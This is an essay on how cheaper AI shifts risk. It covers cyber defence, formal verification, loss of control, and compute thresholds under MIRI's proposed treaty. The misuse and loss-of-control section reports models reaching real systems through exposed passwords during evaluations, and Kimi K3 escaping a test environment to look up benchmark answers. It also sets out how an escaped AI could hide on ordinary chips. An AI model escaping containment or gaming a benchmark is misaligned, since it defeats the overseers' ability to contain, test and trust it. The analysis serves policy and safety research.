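At first, better AI mostly helps the attacker, who would otherwise have found nothing. As the AI improves further, the defender finds nearly every flaw the attacker could use. But this advantage almost disappears if the defender is slow to install fixes, as the last column shows. Then even AI that finds 99% of the flaws leaves the program more exposed than AI that finds 20%.

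The events of 2026 resemble the middle of the table. The head of the NCSC reported that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Yet he also warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Developers can write fixes quickly with AI, but their customers still have to install them.

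David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that attackers can also use AI more freely than defenders. A criminal loses little if their AI agent crashes someone else's server, but a hospital that lets an agent change its own systems without supervision could harm patients. Defenders may become more confident with practice, and *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government has been trying out leading models in its own cyber defence.

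Defenders could escape this race for some programs by proving that a whole class of flaws is absent. Formal verification does this with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. It used to take experts years, which made it too expensive for nearly everyone. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

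Unlike a test, which checks only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input within its stated limits. Those limits are fairly narrow here. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of the computer instead of a physical one. Within those limits, the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors, but they don't stop an attacker from using a stolen password.

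That gap matters because many attackers rely on such basic weaknesses. Still, verification is a strong example of cheap AI helping defenders more than attackers, since one proof protects everyone who uses that version of the library. If the cost keeps falling, developers could prove much more of the world's software secure against this kind of attack. Biology has no equivalent, because nobody can prove that a human body is free of weaknesses or send everyone a corrected version.

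### Misuse by many and loss of control by one

The fourth premise combines two dangers that depend on low cost in different ways. Hostile people are rare, so misuse becomes more likely as more people gain access. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its developer didn't want and people can no longer stop it. This could happen to a single careful company, without any hostile person involved.

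Minor containment failures have already happened. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, usually by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. That August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Nobody had asked these models to leave their tests, though none came close to escaping human control altogether.

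The argument doesn't need its second and third premises when the danger is loss of control. Suppose the first model able to escape human control costs $10 billion to train, and the price never falls. Terrorists will never build one, but the company that can afford to may still lose control of it. Expecting the leading developers to keep their methods secret is therefore a reason to worry less about misuse, but not about losing control of the developers' own models.

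The number of developers also matters less here. If each had an independent 20% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one of five would do so is about 67%. This is a serious increase over the risk from one developer, but far smaller than the growth in the misuse example. It would be smaller still if developers used similar training methods, because they would then tend to fail or succeed together.

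Defence is also harder against a leading model that has escaped than against misuse. Defenders against misuse can usually expect to have better AI than the attacker, but their best remaining AI may be weaker than the escaped model, or may be another copy of it. Toner limits her argument because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in bad hands, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to one form of the problem, in which people gradually hand over control to AI decision-makers. A sudden loss of control may not leave the time for avoiding, defending and remedying that a gradual one does.

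Low costs still make loss of control worse. An escaped AI that runs on a few ordinary chips has more places to hide than one that needs a data centre. Even if the leader keeps its model under control, later developers with less money or less care can build an equally capable one and lose control of it. Falling costs also make it harder for a careful leader to wait. A company that is seven months ahead can spend those months learning to control its next model, but after that another developer may build a similar one without knowing how to control it.

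Cheap models also have some benefit, because they let university researchers study how AI systems deceive people or evade control, which would otherwise require a large company's budget. But the researchers would mostly be studying models weaker than the first ones capable of escaping.

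## Limits on training compute when the requirement keeps falling

Governments could try to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. The usual proposal is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which rules or prohibitions apply. A fixed threshold gets weaker as methods improve, because developers can build more and more capable models without crossing it.

### How a threshold works

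Regulators would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that this amount is easy to calculate, and that a developer who uses less compute without finding better methods gets a weaker model.

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first threshold to take effect was in a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is still in use, though it doesn't ban anything.

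A fixed compute threshold has two problems. It covers more models each year because companies keep training larger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, which could strain the officials who have to check them. Better methods also let developers match today's leading models without reaching the threshold. Raising the threshold would help with the first problem but worsen the second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the argument of AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

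A ban needs a more reliable line than a reporting rule does. *The Closing Window*, which Peter Barnett of MIRI published in August 2026, gives two conditions for one to work:

1. Training an advanced model takes a large cluster of chips that governments can monitor.
2. Models that developers can train below the threshold are not dangerous.

The first condition holds for today's leading models, which take thousands of chips to train. The second is already doubtful for specialised biology models that never needed much compute. For general models, the second condition may hold now and fail later. It could also fail without any change in training, if letting a model reason for longer made it dangerous.

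### The agreement that MIRI proposes

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty around such a ban. They work at MIRI and think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, could plausibly cause human extinction if developers built it before they knew how to give it safe goals. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop this, potentially for decades. The draft sets these limits:

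| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any permitted training run above 10²² FLOP | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

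NVIDIA's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. The limit on clusters therefore makes a banned training run impractically slow on unmonitored chips.

The limit is lower than the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, but they couldn't train them much further. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which also set limits below what its members already had and required them to scrap dozens of warships.

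The compute threshold is low partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also cites the progress researchers would make before any agreement took effect. The thresholds are guesses, and the draft agreement includes a way to change them. The head of a technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. As training methods improved, the coalition would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, and either country could block a lasting reduction each time.

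### How long a margin lasts

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, a thousand times MIRI's limit. If the requirement falls by a factor of f each year, it will reach the limit of 10²⁴ in log 1,000 ÷ log f years. The table uses the threefold annual fall that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, Ho's later best guess of tenfold, and the 60-fold figure in the title of MIRI's study of catch-up progress. The last column shows how many H100s the coalition could leave unmonitored after two years and keep the protection that a limit of 16 gives at the start.

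| Fall per year | Until the model fits under the ban | Until it needs no approval | Unmonitored H100s after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 10.5 years | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 5 years | 0.16 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 2.8 years | 0.004 |

If its members agreed, the coalition could quickly lower a treaty's limit on training compute, but finding the chips to enforce it would be much harder. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model kept falling, ordinary home computers would eventually be enough. The researchers doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

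The 60-fold rate is probably too pessimistic for a ban that works, because it measures catch-up progress, and such a ban would leave no dangerous models to learn from. A threshold that only triggers reporting doesn't have this advantage, because the leading companies keep training models above it.

The margin could also last longer because many methods save less compute in small training runs. Efficiency would have to double about ten times to use up a thousandfold margin. At Forethought's rates, that would take 5.8 years for each year's largest runs and 10.8 years for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Runs just below MIRI's limit are a million times larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so their margin may last less than 10.8 years.

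The margin could be shorter. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁷, a tenfold annual fall leaves two years instead of three. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Governments might get little warning of another such invention. A software explosion that made training a thousand times as efficient in six months would use up the whole margin in that time, at least for anyone who knew the methods.

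### Inventions that took little compute

A ban on large training runs would stay effective for longer if researchers needed large runs to find better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in the main phase of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough information, Barnett estimated the total compute used in that paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

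A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations. So would a limit of eight H100s, which is half the number that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, and researchers could check them without training a whole model. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. That is about one 25,000th of the amount that MIRI's draft would ban, and far below the level that would require permission.

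Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. By the same reasoning, US chip export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries, which probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research. MIRI favours limits on compute, so it had little reason to want this result.

However, the catalogue leaves out failed experiments, earlier work that an invention built on, and later tests at larger scale, so the research took more compute than the figures show. Researchers under a cap would probably be more careful with their compute, though. The count also gives a minor refinement the same weight as the Transformer. Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow research after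 all.

Gundlach and colleagues are more optimistic about caps. If most gains in efficiency appear only in large runs, they argue, limits on compute may substantially slow progress, because researchers could neither use such gains nor easily discover them. This is compatible with Barnett's result, but it gives less protection than it seems to. Only methods that help below 10²⁴ FLOP threaten a ban on runs above that size, and researchers can test those methods without breaking the ban. The Transformer took little compute to invent, and by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate it was already about 77 times as efficient as the older type of network at the scales of 2017.

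### Why the proposal restricts research

*The Closing Window* rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, but the spread of untracked chips as only difficult to reverse. Barnett doesn't argue for this rating separately, but an obvious reason is that governments can collect chips, and chips wear out. Once a method is published, thousands of people know it and can use it on whatever hardware they have. A government that waits five years to set a threshold therefore can't regain the margin it lost in the meantime.

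Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A thousandfold margin would last 20 years only if the compute requirement fell by no more than about 1.4-fold a year, which would halve it every two years. At the threefold rate it halves every seven and a half months, so research would have to slow down a great deal to make a decades-long halt possible.

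MIRI's draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain legal. Training runs that need approval could use only techniques on an official list. The draft counts selecting training data as a technique. This is necessary because better data may account for much of the fall in the compute requirement.

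To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and a centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work. Both are useful precedents, but AI researchers, unlike nuclear scientists, can do a lot without rare materials. Scher and colleagues also accept that the agreement would not withstand a new kind of AI that needed far less compute, and Byrnes expects such an AI to be developed.

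Limits on human researchers would achieve much less if AI could do the research. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence, so people could keep using them under fairly light supervision. That position is harder to defend in December 2026, now that METR has attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. If existing models can substantially speed up AI research, the coalition would have to monitor what people do with them, which is much harder than preventing training, according to *The Closing Window*. Banning the models would not solve this, because a company can't prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy.

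### Buying time for defences

Pilz and colleagues expect less from limits on compute. They think governments can address the most severe risks "at least for a time" by overseeing the largest developers, but that smaller developers will eventually reach the same capabilities. They think governments should make the leading developers test their models and share what they find, then use the time before others catch up to build defences. An extra three years would be very valuable for this, given that Toner's adaptation buffer currently lasts only months in hacking.

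Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, will be too hard to defend against, and that attackers could have the advantage for a while even where defence eventually wins. They also expect superintelligence to produce new kinds of weapon, and call it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. They give examples but don't estimate the probability, so "overwhelmingly" is stronger than their evidence supports. But the biological example alone is a serious problem for a plan that relies entirely on defence.

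The two positions overlap. Pilz and colleagues also want governments to prepare to restrict capabilities that heavily favour attackers, and MIRI's halt is meant to gain time too, in its case for research on controlling AI. They disagree mainly about how much time the world needs and what could go wrong first.

Some people think a short halt would be enough, because AI could do the safety research. Scher and colleagues respond that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that more capable ones may not be trustworthy enough to work on it. That is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but a long ban would leave safety researchers with no stronger models to study.

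### Cost, enforcement and concentrated power

Under MIRI's proposed agreement, the world would give up whatever more capable AI could have done for medicine and science, investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Scher and colleagues point out that people could still use existing models and build new ones for narrow purposes. They mainly argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries to prevent far smaller disasters. Someone who thought the chance was one in 10,000 could reasonably disagree, as could someone who thought the agreement would collapse and leave the risk about the same.

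The agreement would also need governments that want it. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign. They estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It might take less time now, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind the best public models when it came out. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest starting with small steps that build trust. *The Closing Window* likewise recommends steps governments could take today without halting anything, such as finding out where AI chips are, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, and developing ways to check what chips are doing. These steps are much easier to defend than the full agreement because they would be useful under many kinds of regulation.

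If a country openly broke the agreement, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI projects. In extreme cases, according to *The Closing Window*, they might use military force to do so. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to stop their own companies would probably be worried enough to act against other countries. But a threat against a nuclear power is not very credible, and carrying it out could cause a different catastrophe.

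Chips make this problem worse because the draft lets countries keep them and go on producing them under supervision, so a country that left the agreement could start a large training run quickly. Ten years of accumulating chips while training was frozen would also create a large overhang. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them, which might give the rest of the world a decade or more to respond, but decided against it because people would lose access to existing AI. As a compromise, the draft allows the coalition to limit how many chips the world produces each year.

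The last objection is that the agreement would concentrate too much power. The United States and China could each veto changes, and governments would supervise most of the world's AI chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse this power, but they consider the alternative worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world.

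That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and a single group is likely to control it. It also barely accounts for how intrusive the agreement would become over time. At first, inspectors would visit data centres. If the compute requirement fell threefold a year, they would need to track individual chips within three years to get the same protection. Limits on research would slow the fall, but more of the supervision would then be of people rather than machines.
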